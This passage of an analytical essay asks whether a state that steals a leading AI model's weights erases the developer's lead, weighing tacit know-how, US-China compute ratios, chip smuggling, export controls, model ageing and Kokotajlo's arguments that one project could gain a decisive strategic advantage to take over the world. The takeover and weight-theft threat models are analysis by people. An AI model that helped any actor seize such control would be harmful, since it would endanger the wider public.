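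Most of the tacit knowledge lies in training a successor. Engineers have to choose and clean the data and judge which ideas from small experiments will still work at full size. The weights result from many such decisions, but they contain no record of the alternatives the developer tried and dropped.

### What else a thief needs

A model is useful only with other things that its developer has and a thief may lack. The table shows which of them matter for each purpose.

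| The thief needs | To run the model | To fine-tune it | To train a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software, which runs the model for many users at once | Yes; a slow version is enough for a few users | A basic version, to test the results | To use the successor |
| Hardware that suits the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, and far more of it |
| A data pipeline, which collects, cleans and orders the training data | No | A small set of examples | Yes, at full scale |
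| Post-training recipes, the methods that turn a raw text predictor into a capable assistant | No, the weights already include the results | Some of them | Yes |
| Evaluation, the tests of what a model can do | To check that the copy works | To check that nothing else got worse | To choose between designs throughout |
| Products and users | Only to sell the model or spread its use | Only to sell it | For income and feedback |

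A thief with plenty of chips can still have trouble running the stolen model quickly. Developers tune their software to particular chips, so a model that runs quickly on one maker's chips may run slowly on another's until engineers rewrite the most demanding parts of the software. The next view of the lead depends on how many chips the thief needs.

Post-training is different because the thief gets the benefit without the method. A developer may spend months teaching a model to write reliable code, and the stolen copy writes code just as reliably. The thief needs the method only if it wants to teach the same skill to a model of its own.

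How much products and users matter depends on who the thief is. A company needs customers, and it could hardly advertise a stolen American model. An intelligence agency can use the model to find software flaws or translate intercepted messages without having any customers. The know-how view is therefore more convincing for commercial rivals than for spies, who may not care about building the next model.

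### Three replies to the know-how view

People who think that theft ends a lead can accept most of this history and still reply that it doesn't fit AI.

#### The thief will take the code as well

Several participants in the forum discussion said that someone who can steal the weights can very likely steal at least part of the code. The person who asked the question concluded that "steal the weights" must be shorthand for taking the other necessary parts too. Stealing both is plausible, since the code is smaller than the weights and more employees work with it. A thief with the code that runs the model would not need to guess the architecture, so the estimate of millions of person-years would no longer apply.

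Not every theft would include the code, though. An insider who copied a storage server might get only the weights, and a developer could keep the two on separate systems. Code is also still explicit knowledge. Livermore's designers had all of that knowledge from Los Alamos and still failed twice when they tried something new.

#### Both sides have able staff

Chinese companies already train their own models, which Lohn puts about half a year behind the American leaders. They have most of the absorptive capacity that Gilli and Gilli describe, and a country this close behind is "almost there" in their sense. Russia, Iran and North Korea, the other thieves Aschenbrenner worries about, would have more to learn, although running a stolen model would take a much smaller team than training one. Staff who change employers also carry know-how between companies.

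A thief that lacks the leader's know-how can fall back to its original lag, but no further. Suppose the rival from the earlier example, which is six months behind and needs a month to get a stolen model working, learns nothing from the model. Its best model is one month out of date when it starts working, and falls another month behind with each month that passes. Six months after the theft, the rival's own models have caught up with the stolen one, and it is six months behind again. If it learned something from the stolen model, its lag will end up shorter than before.

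#### The stolen model can do the engineering

Unlike a bomb, a capable language model can help a thief make up for missing know-how. It can read unfamiliar code, suggest why a program fails and write a replacement. A thief could use it to work on the software that runs it and later on its successor, and could get help from an open-weight model until the stolen one was working. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019, before language models could write long working programs, that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not substitute for them. Their doubt now applies mainly to the hardest research decisions.

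The most serious reply to this view is that know-how may not be held only by people. If a developer built an AI that could do most of its researchers' work, much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi found in a few dozen designers would have an equivalent in the model's weights. A thief who took the weights would get something closer to copies of the Los Alamos staff than to Fuchs's sketch.

Today's models would give a thief less than that. Unless its developer trained it on internal documents, a model won't contain the unpublished methods used to build it. It may also write software well but be poor at deciding which experiment is worth a month of a data centre's time. As models get better at such decisions, tacit knowledge will protect the leader less.

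### Which case is closest

None of the weapons is a good comparison for running a stolen model. Soviet and Chinese engineers had to manufacture what they copied, and most of their trouble came from making plutonium, turbine blades or airframes to the required standard. A thief who copies weights has nothing to manufacture. The remaining difficulties, such as getting the software right and adapting it to other chips, are more like learning to fly a captured aircraft than building one. The need for know-how therefore gives a leader little protection against a thief running its model.

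If China stole the weights, the closest precedent for training a successor would be the B-29. In both cases a capable industry not far behind gets a complete working example of something it was already trying to make. The stealth fighter is a weaker comparison because China had both blueprints and a wreck but was held back by the precision manufacture of engines, and a stolen model requires nothing like that. The bomber comparison still overstates what weights can teach, because Soviet engineers could measure every part of the aircraft, while weights reveal little about how to train a model. If the leader changed its methods completely between one model and the next, the thief would be in Livermore's position, with full records of the old design and no experience of the new one.

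## The view that computing power decides once models can be copied

Some people expect the country with more chips to stay ahead even after a rival steals its best model, because chips, unlike weights or code, cannot be copied over a network.

### Greenblatt's inference from theft to compute

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the American AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out this view in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (2025). After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models that rivalled American ones, some people concluded that China would be only slightly behind when AI became powerful enough to transform the world. Greenblatt saw little reason to change his forecast, because he already expected that if such AI arrived soon, China would steal American models and so have equally good ones.

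Greenblatt thinks American companies will have inadequate security in that case, and that China will probably steal both their models and their algorithmic secrets. He expects that the United States would likewise steal a Chinese company's models if that company were ahead and kept them private. Both sides would then have roughly the same AI, but they would still differ in compute, in how long they take to adapt the AI, and in how well they use it. He considers compute the most important of these differences, because the AI itself can help a thief adapt it and find uses for it.

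Greenblatt agrees with Aschenbrenner that theft is likely but doesn't think it decides who wins. He still wants strong security, especially before anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He expects developers to be able to protect their models by then, so he is discussing the theft of earlier models, including ones that can fully replace human experts.

### What extra chips do for their owner

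Each running copy of a large model occupies a certain number of chips, so an owner with seven times as many chips as a rival can run seven times as many copies. If each copy can do a researcher's job, the owner has a research staff seven times as large, even though both sides have the same weights. The owner can also use some of the extra chips to make each copy work faster, because a chip usually handles many requests at once and finishes each one sooner when it handles fewer.

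Research also takes chips for experiments. Developers test new training methods on small models and then on larger ones. AI systems doing research would spend much of their time waiting if they thought of ideas faster than the available chips could test them. A thief with few chips must divide them between running these systems and testing their ideas.

Compute can also pay for more compute, as in RAND's account of decisive economic advantage. A commenter on Greenblatt's post contrasted compute with nuclear weapons, which only cost their owner money.

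### An illustration with seven times the compute

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that research speed grows in proportion to compute raised to some power *k*. Then:

thief's speed ÷ leader's speed = (thief's compute ÷ leader's compute)^*k*

If *k* is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed of research. If *k* is 0.5, it makes research only about 41 percent faster. Suppose the leader and the thief start with the same model, but the leader has seven times the compute. The thief's research then runs at about 14 percent of the leader's speed if *k* is 1, and about 38 percent if *k* is 0.5.

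The theft closes the gap on the first day. Over the next year, the thief does as much research as the leader does in 1.7 months if *k* is 1, or in 4.5 months if *k* is 0.5, so the thief ends the year 10.3 or 7.5 months of the leader's work behind.

The same formula changes Banerjee's example, in which a model makes research five times faster and the leader gains four years on its follower every year if nobody steals the model. If *k* is 0.5, a follower that stole the model but had a seventh of the leader's compute would work at 1.9 times normal speed, and the leader would still gain about three years on it every year. The stolen model would help the follower much less than if it had as many chips as the leader.

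This calculation assumes a single theft. A thief that kept stealing each new model would be behind only in how many copies it could run, so even on this view security affects how large the gap becomes.

### Evidence on *k*

*k* is probably below 1, because seven times as many researchers will duplicate some of each other's work, and some experiments cannot start until others have finished. A training run that takes three months delays everyone waiting for its result.

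Evidence on the actual value of *k* is indirect. In its introduction to a database of who uses AI chips, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025. If *k* were 1 and nothing else had changed, OpenAI's research would have become 17 times faster. Judging by its products, the speedup was much smaller, which points to a *k* well below 1. But OpenAI did not hire 17 times as many researchers, and further improvements may have become harder to find. Once AI does the research, more chips will mean more researchers as well as more experiments, so *k* could be higher than it is today.

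IFP estimated that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers roughly half of that lead for China, according to a second-hand summary in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). This estimate is not enough to determine *k*. At the fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute given by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a 16-fold increase takes a little over a year. The 13 months may therefore mostly reflect how long a follower needs to match the leader's training compute, rather than how fast its researchers work.

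The case for compute is reasonably strong if *k* is 0.5. If *k* were only 0.25, a thief with a seventh of the leader's compute would work at 61 percent of the leader's speed, and good know-how or fewer safety precautions could make up much of the difference.

### How much compute each country has

The real ratio is close to the one in the example. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the world's AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. That is just over seven to one. Projected spending has a similar ratio. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the biggest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and China's main technology companies about $102 billion.

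The American share of new compute has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's figures in more detail, puts it at 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has received 18 percent of the chips by number since 2022, but they were less powerful on average.

These shares count chips by location, but Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. According to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, IFP estimates that rented chips could make up a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If rented chips made up a quarter, China's share would rise from 10 to about 13 percent, and the American advantage would fall to somewhat over five to one. Counting the chips that American companies use abroad would push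 the ratio back up.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022.) The upper figure is nearly half of the 20 million H100-equivalents the post counts as sold worldwide since 2022, so it makes more sense as an upper limit than as a likely value.

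China is further behind by other measures. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training models, according to the Russian-language ServerNews report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

The gap may also be wider than seven to one for running models, because the newest chips are especially good at this. Epoch compared chips by how many requests they could serve for AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 does eight times as much as the older H200, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, provides about 73 percent of the world's capacity for serving agents but only half of its raw computing power. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China. Epoch's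 measure is theoretical, though, and in a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed.

### Where China gets its chips

ServerNews reports that IFP estimates China can use about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, and that this will grow to 8.8 million in 2027. Chips designed by American companies will provide about 65 percent of that compute.

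#### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two methods. It added up the smuggling reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000, and adjusted for undetected cases. It also estimated how many dealers were selling smuggled chips inside China and how many chips each sold.

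The range is wide mostly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

#### Domestic production

China's own production of AI chips is small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's strongest current chip has about half the computing power of an H100.

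Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, though CXMT is reportedly at an early production stage.

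Chinese accounts are more optimistic. *GT Voice*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that years of export controls have pushed China to build an AI industry that can do without American chips. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that the company outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, but admitted that it cannot meet demand there.

The table applies the example's formula to these ratios to show how fast a thief could do research with the leader's model.

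| American advantage | What the ratio compares | Thief's speed if *k* = 1 | Thief's speed if *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | Compute that each side can use, roughly adjusted for China's rented chips | 20% | 45% |
| 7 to 1 | Compute in each country, added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 14% | 38% |
| 16 to 1 | Compute for training (IFP) | 6% | 25% |
| 25 to 1 | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4% | 20% |

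The last row is closest to what would happen if China had to rely on its own chips. Until then, importing, smuggling and renting foreign chips keep the ratio much lower.

### Objections to the compute view

#### Some uses need few copies

A thief may want the model for something other than AI research. Finding a flaw in a power company's software or solving a problem in weapons design, for example, might take a few hundred copies running for a few weeks. Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens of output from its Fable model, or about 750,000 words, according to Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. At that price, a million dollars buys about 15 billion words, which many states could afford.

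The leader's extra chips help only partly. It can run more copies of its model to look for flaws in its own software, but it has to fix nearly all the serious ones, while an attacker needs to find only one that is still open. This is a strong objection to the idea that compute makes theft harmless, but it doesn't refute Greenblatt, who compares the overall strength of the two sides.

Compute may not decide a military contest either. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked who would win if both sides had the same superintelligent AI, but one had ten times the compute and the other had five times as many drones. China's manufacturing industry could matter a great deal in such a fight.

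#### Efficiency reduces the compute that a rival needs

Chinese developers have done better with limited chips than many Americans expected. Gordon reports that the developer Moonshot claimed its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, came close to Fable's level. Meituan, best known for delivering food, said it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips. An analyst Gordon interviewed thought the chip shortage had made Chinese laboratories more careful with their resources.

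Efficiency gains do not necessarily reduce the leader's advantage, because the leader can use them too. If a new method lets both sides run twice as many copies on the same chips, the ratio stays at seven to one. Many Chinese developers publish their models, which makes their methods easier for Americans to learn. A rival narrows the gap only with methods the leader doesn't have, and a state that steals the leader's algorithmic insights gets methods the leader already uses.

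Efficiency matters more for tasks of a fixed size. If finding a certain kind of software flaw takes 1,000 chips today, it may take 300 in a year, and a state with 500 chips could then do it. So efficiency adds to the worry about cyber attacks and weapons but leaves the argument about research mostly intact.

#### A state can concentrate its chips in one project

The seven-to-one ratio compares countries, but the contest could be between two projects. At the end of 2025, China had about two million H100-equivalents, judging by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI, and used roughly half for research and the rest to serve customers. If the Chinese government had put half of the country's chips into a single project, that project would have had slightly more research compute than OpenAI.

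The most serious objection to the example is that the United States could answer by pooling its own chips, and it has far more of them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and finds that most of that compute probably doesn't go to developers of frontier models. But the government would have to persuade or force those companies to give up capacity that their customers pay for. Otherwise, the seven-to-one advantage would be mostly theoretical.

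China would also face practical problems. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site. A project with a million H100-equivalents would need about a dozen sites of that size. Connecting them for one training run would be difficult, but running copies of a stolen model on them would be much easier because the copies can work independently.

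### Controls on chips that run models

If compute decides the contest after a theft, a government can protect its lead by limiting a rival's access to chips. A country that has to train its own frontier model needs a huge number of chips that can exchange data quickly, so limiting those chips might be enough to hold it back. A country that steals a model already has the results of that training, so Greenblatt argues that export controls also need to cover hardware for inference, which means running a finished model.

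Export controls that focus on raw computing power can allow exports of chips that run models well. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with earlier American limits. It does arithmetic much more slowly than an H100, but its fast memory suits it to running models. By April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence to export H20s to China, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI. Epoch counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, but its measure covers only arithmetic, so it probably understates how many copies of a model they could run. The United States lifted the restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports itself.

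In January 2026, the US government began considering applications to sell China the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to speed up approvals. These sales made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to ServerNews. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On Greenblatt's view, selling H200s to China would do lasting damage even if it never trained a model on them, because it could use them to run a stolen one.

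Washington has also moved to restrict renting. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export chips to any data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling, now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

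Apart from an exemption for systems that recommend products or posts, the rule seems to treat training a model and running one alike, as it should if Greenblatt is right. But the 750-chip limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. A company training a large model would need linked chips, whereas one running a stolen model could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected places. Unless the customer checks the rule requires catch this, it will restrict training more than running.

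Chip controls also have to be in place before the theft. A ban would not remove the chips already in China, but those chips would matter less each year because the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A state that stole a model soon after buying millions of chips would gain the most.

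## The view that a stolen model ages too fast to matter

A stolen model loses value as better models come out, just as chips do. The developer keeps improving its models after the theft, and may have a better one by the time the thief has the copy running. People who make this argument accept that states can steal weights, but think a leader can stay ahead despite the thefts by improving quickly, so a fast developer needs security less than a slow one. How well that works depends on how fast the best models improve and how long the thief takes to adapt the copy.

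### How long a top model stays on top

Epoch AI has measured how long each leading model keeps the lead. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By June 2026, 17 models had held the lead since GPT-4, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

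The turnover has continued since then. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By November newer models from the same two companies were on top (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points on 27 October. By mid-November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led that index with 65, having passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

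At seven weeks per leader, about two newer models would usually take the lead during the three months a thief might need to get a model running. But this count makes models seem to age faster than they do, because Epoch AI treats any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, or less than two points every seven weeks. The uncertainty in a single model's score is larger than that. For GPT-5.5 Pro, which led in June 2026, the range is 158 to 170. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the recent steps between leaders as faster but smaller.

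The count also covers models, not companies. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI led for about seven months in 2025, from o3 in April until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, but four of its models took the top place during that time. The United States also keeps its lead when Google passes OpenAI. A Chinese agency with a stolen OpenAI model would care how far the American frontier had moved, which is about 3.5 points in three months.

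### How long a stolen model is worth having

A stolen model helps a rival most while it is better than anything the rival could have built itself. That period is roughly the time by which the rival usually trails the leader, minus the time it needs to adapt the model. A rival that is six months behind and needs three months to adapt the model gets about three months of advantage, while one that needs six months to adapt it gets none.

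OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scores 153.8 on Epoch AI's index, in December 2025. If a Chinese agency had copied it that day and taken three months to get it working, the copy would have been ready in mid-March 2026. By then OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.4, which scores 156.2. In May the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, which scores 153.2, too close to GPT-5.2's score to show which model is better. So the theft would have put the agency ahead of China's public models for ten weeks at most.

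This is good evidence for the ageing argument when the stolen model has been released and the rival is only half a year behind. The evidence is much weaker for an unreleased model. If the agency had taken GPT-5.2 two months before its release, the advantage would have lasted about four months instead of ten weeks. A model that was never released could stay useful even longer, because the rival would have no public version to study or distil.

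A stolen model also keeps its abilities when a better one appears. If it can find flaws in a power company's software, it can still do so a year later, unless someone has fixed the flaws. A newer model may help the power company fix them first, but only if the company uses it. The thief also keeps the results of any research done with the stolen model during its useful months.

### Kokotajlo's case that a lead can survive leaks

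Faster progress doesn't necessarily strengthen the ageing argument. More new models would appear while the thief was adapting the old one, but a faster takeoff also changes how much a lead of a few months matters. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published an argument about this and later decided that an important part of it was wrong.

In the usual picture of a slow or "soft" takeoff, growth is continuous and many projects share in it. Kokotajlo had heard Paul Christiano describe the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people inferred that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because others would be only slightly behind and would buy or steal its technology. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's description but disputed the inference. He put the chance that one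 project would become able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

He argues from military history that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, he thinks only ammunition would limit the newer ones. So a country 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. If future progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (about four months) should be enough.

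One reader objected that if the Germany of 1939 had travelled back to 1910, its tanks would soon have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. Another reader pointed out that the 30 years apply to great powers, which already control a large share of the world's resources. A company would have to grow much more and so would need a longer lead.

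Kokotajlo claimed that leaks and successful spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times just because research did. Spies would still be people working their way into companies and governments, using much the same internet infrastructure. If secrets leak at roughly today's rate while research runs far faster, a leader can build up a large store of private innovations before rivals get them. His example was the Soviet bomb, which came four years after the American one despite the spies.

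Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo answered that a whole economy can leak in far more ways than one AI project. He also expected that investors or governments would support a project for about five years while it kept its innovations to itself. At the time, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year.

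He imagined a leading company that "goes quiet" when it is one year ahead. Spying, leaks and sales narrow its lead to six months halfway through the takeoff. But by then, he wrote, six months would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own range of speeds gives only 5 to 50 years, and the lower end is well short of the 30 years his argument requires.

### The mistake in the argument

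Kokotajlo later retracted one of the main steps. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.) When everyone innovates ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many private ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

He showed this with a toy model in which each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can already use. A project can publish an idea, which makes it available to everyone, or keep it private, so that others get it only by discovering it themselves.

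Suppose first that nobody shares anything. If the leader has *L* ideas, the follower has *F*, and both stocks grow at the same rate *r*, then:

calendar lead = ln(*L* ÷ *F*) ÷ *r*

Both stocks grow by the same percentage, so the ratio *L* ÷ *F* and the calendar lead stay the same. For example, if the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100 and both double every year, the leader is one year ahead. After three years they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the leader is still one year ahead. Kokotajlo compares this with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first.

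The result changes if most new ideas are shared. Suppose the leader discovers only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research that its rivals can also use. In the car comparison, this is like a strong wind pushing both cars forward equally. The distance between them still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a great deal.

Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If public research speeds up until the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo thought that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

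In this model, stolen insights have the same effect as published ones, except that only the thief benefits. A thief can read fewer ideas off stolen weights, but an AI system that does research can produce new ones. Either way, the share of progress that stays private keeps the calendar lead from shrinking, so this model gives a leader reason to care about security as well as speed.

Part of the case survived the correction. Kokotajlo still believed that the lead needed for a decisive advantage gets shorter as progress speeds up, and that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. When a reader asked whether the ability to win depends on the lead in ideas rather than time, Kokotajlo thought it might, and that a better model would probably be built that way. If so, a company could keep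 its advantage as its lead in time shrinks, since its lead in ideas can grow even when most research is public.

### Christiano and the question of who keeps secrets

Christiano's own objection was mainly that a company that sells its technology uses the income to develop more. One that keeps everything private earns less, buys less compute and falls behind, unless its technology is so good that it could have grown to dominate by selling it. Investors can support such a company for a few years in today's economy, but in a takeoff they would soon be poor compared with whoever was selling AI.

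He was more open to the idea that a state could do it. He agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo pointed out that a government can fund a secret project by taxing an economy that keeps trading. So the two disagreed less about the contest between the United States and China than their posts suggest. Kokotajlo was more worried about a company gaining control of its own government through lobbying and activism than about one fighting a war against it.

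They also discussed how a takeoff would affect spying. Kokotajlo expected theft to matter more, even if it sped up less than research. He thought successful thefts would become only somewhat more common, but each would be far more rewarding because it would capture much more progress. This fits poorly with the idea that a fast leader can be careless. On his view, a thief would gain most from a few well-timed operations.

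A commenter on the review argued that people's habits and institutions adapt more slowly than technology, so a leader could keep more ideas private than anyone did during earlier periods of rapid growth. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time, but was unsure whether slower spying would offset the automatic shrinking of the lead in calendar time.

### An illustration at two research speeds

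A worked example can show how the calendar lead differs from the capability gap after a theft. Its figures are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a state steals the leader's best model and needs three months to get it running. From then on, it does research at 0.4 of the leader's speed, about what a thief with a seventh of the leader's compute would manage if *k* is 0.5. The leader's advantage, in months of its own progress, is:

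advantage = adaptation time + (1 − thief's relative speed) × months since the thief started running the model

After a year of running the model, this comes to 3 + 0.6 × 12, or 10.2 months. The research multiplier does not appear in the formula, so the answer is the same whether AI makes research ten times faster or no faster. Measured in research at today's normal pace, the advantage is 10.2 months times the leader's research multiplier.

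Without the theft, the rival starts six months of normal-speed research behind. It has the same shortage of compute and gets no help from AI, so it works at 0.4 times normal speed throughout.

| Fifteen months after the date of the theft | Research multiplier of 1 | Research multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's research since the theft, at normal pace | 15 months | 150 months |
| Thief's research with the stolen model, at normal pace | 4.8 months | 48 months |
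| Leader's advantage, in normal-pace research | 10.2 months | 102 months |
| Leader's advantage, in months of its own progress | 10.2 months | 10.2 months |
| Leader's advantage without the theft, in months of its own progress | 15 months | 15 months |

The theft cuts the lead from 15 months to 10.2, whether research runs at normal speed or ten times as fast. But at ten times normal speed, 10.2 months of research equals eight and a half years at the normal pace. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a 10.2-month lead at normal speed is about 12 points, a little more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At the faster speed, the lead would be ten times as many points, if the index could be extended that far.

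The leader was at the thief's present level 10.2 months ago. The thief works more slowly, so it would take longer than that to reach the leader's present level. At 0.4 of the leader's speed, it would need 25.5 months, again with either multiplier.

In a fast takeoff, a stolen model falls further behind the leader's in capability, but the theft is no less useful. In the example, stealing the model saves the rival 4.8 months of normal research in the slow case and 48 in the fast one. The leader can be much further ahead after a theft in the fast case than in the slow one and still have lost far more to it.

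Most of the thief's disadvantage comes from slower research, not from the stolen model's ageing. Of the 10.2 months, three come from the adaptation time and 7.2 from slower research afterwards. A thief that matched the leader's speed would stay three months behind, and one that worked 20 percent faster would overtake the leader after 15 months. Ageing alone therefore gives the leader a lead as long as the adaptation time, and any further lead depends on compute or know-how.

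Today's research multiplier is probably closer to 1 than to 10. The newsletter *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that evaluators found Anthropic's pace had doubled. This account is second-hand, and "pace" may not mean the same thing as the multiplier. If it does, the same 10.2-month lead would contain about 20 months of normal research.

The example also assumes that adaptation takes three months at either speed, and readers of Kokotajlo's 2019 post disagreed about that. One thought that three years, let alone 0.3, might not be enough for a team to learn to use stolen source code as skilfully as its owners. Another expected learning to speed up along with everything else, since AI could automate much of the testing and tuning. If adaptation took a tenth as long in the fast case, the leader's advantage would fall from 10.2 months to 7.5.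 This would help the thief, but less than extra compute would.

### What the example leaves out

#### The stolen model's effect on research

In the fast case, the thief gets the leader's multiplier of 10 as soon as the stolen model runs, and the multiplier then stays at 10 for both sides. During a real takeoff, the multiplier would rise with each new model, so it would matter a great deal which model the thief had taken.

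Suppose the stolen model makes research twice as fast, and the leader then develops one that makes it 10 times as fast. The thief's speed is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 of normal, so in a year it does 9.6 months of normal-pace research while the leader does 120. If it had stolen the later model, it would have done 48. The figure of 9.6 is somewhat too low, because the thief's own research would improve the model during the year. Even so, this is the strongest case for the ageing argument. A model stolen early in a fast takeoff could within months become nearly useless for keeping up.

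Timing can also favour the thief. A state that stole the model just after a developer's breakthrough would have the multiplier that was driving the developer's progress, so the developer's fast pace would not protect it as it does against earlier thefts. Aschenbrenner fears this kind of theft most.

#### Repeated thefts

A thief can reset the gap by stealing again. In the example, with one theft a year, the leader's advantage would fall to 3 months each time a new stolen model started running, then grow to 10.2 months before the next one did. With a theft every six months, it would range from 3 to 6.6 months. It would never fall below the adaptation time, however often the thief stole.

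Stealing every model that leads Epoch's index would take seven or eight successful operations a year. The top cyber powers could manage that against a developer whose security ordinary state operations can defeat. If only a top-priority operation could succeed, a state would have to use several of the few it can run on one developer. But successive leaders are often only a point or two apart, so one or two thefts a year would provide most of the benefit of stealing them all.

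#### Too little time for spies

A fast takeoff gives a thief fewer chances to steal a model. With research ten times faster, a takeoff might last only about four months. A thief who needs three months to adapt a stolen model would have to steal it in the first month to use it before the takeoff ends. State operations of the kind RAND describes take a year or more, so a state that began preparing when the takeoff started would be too late.

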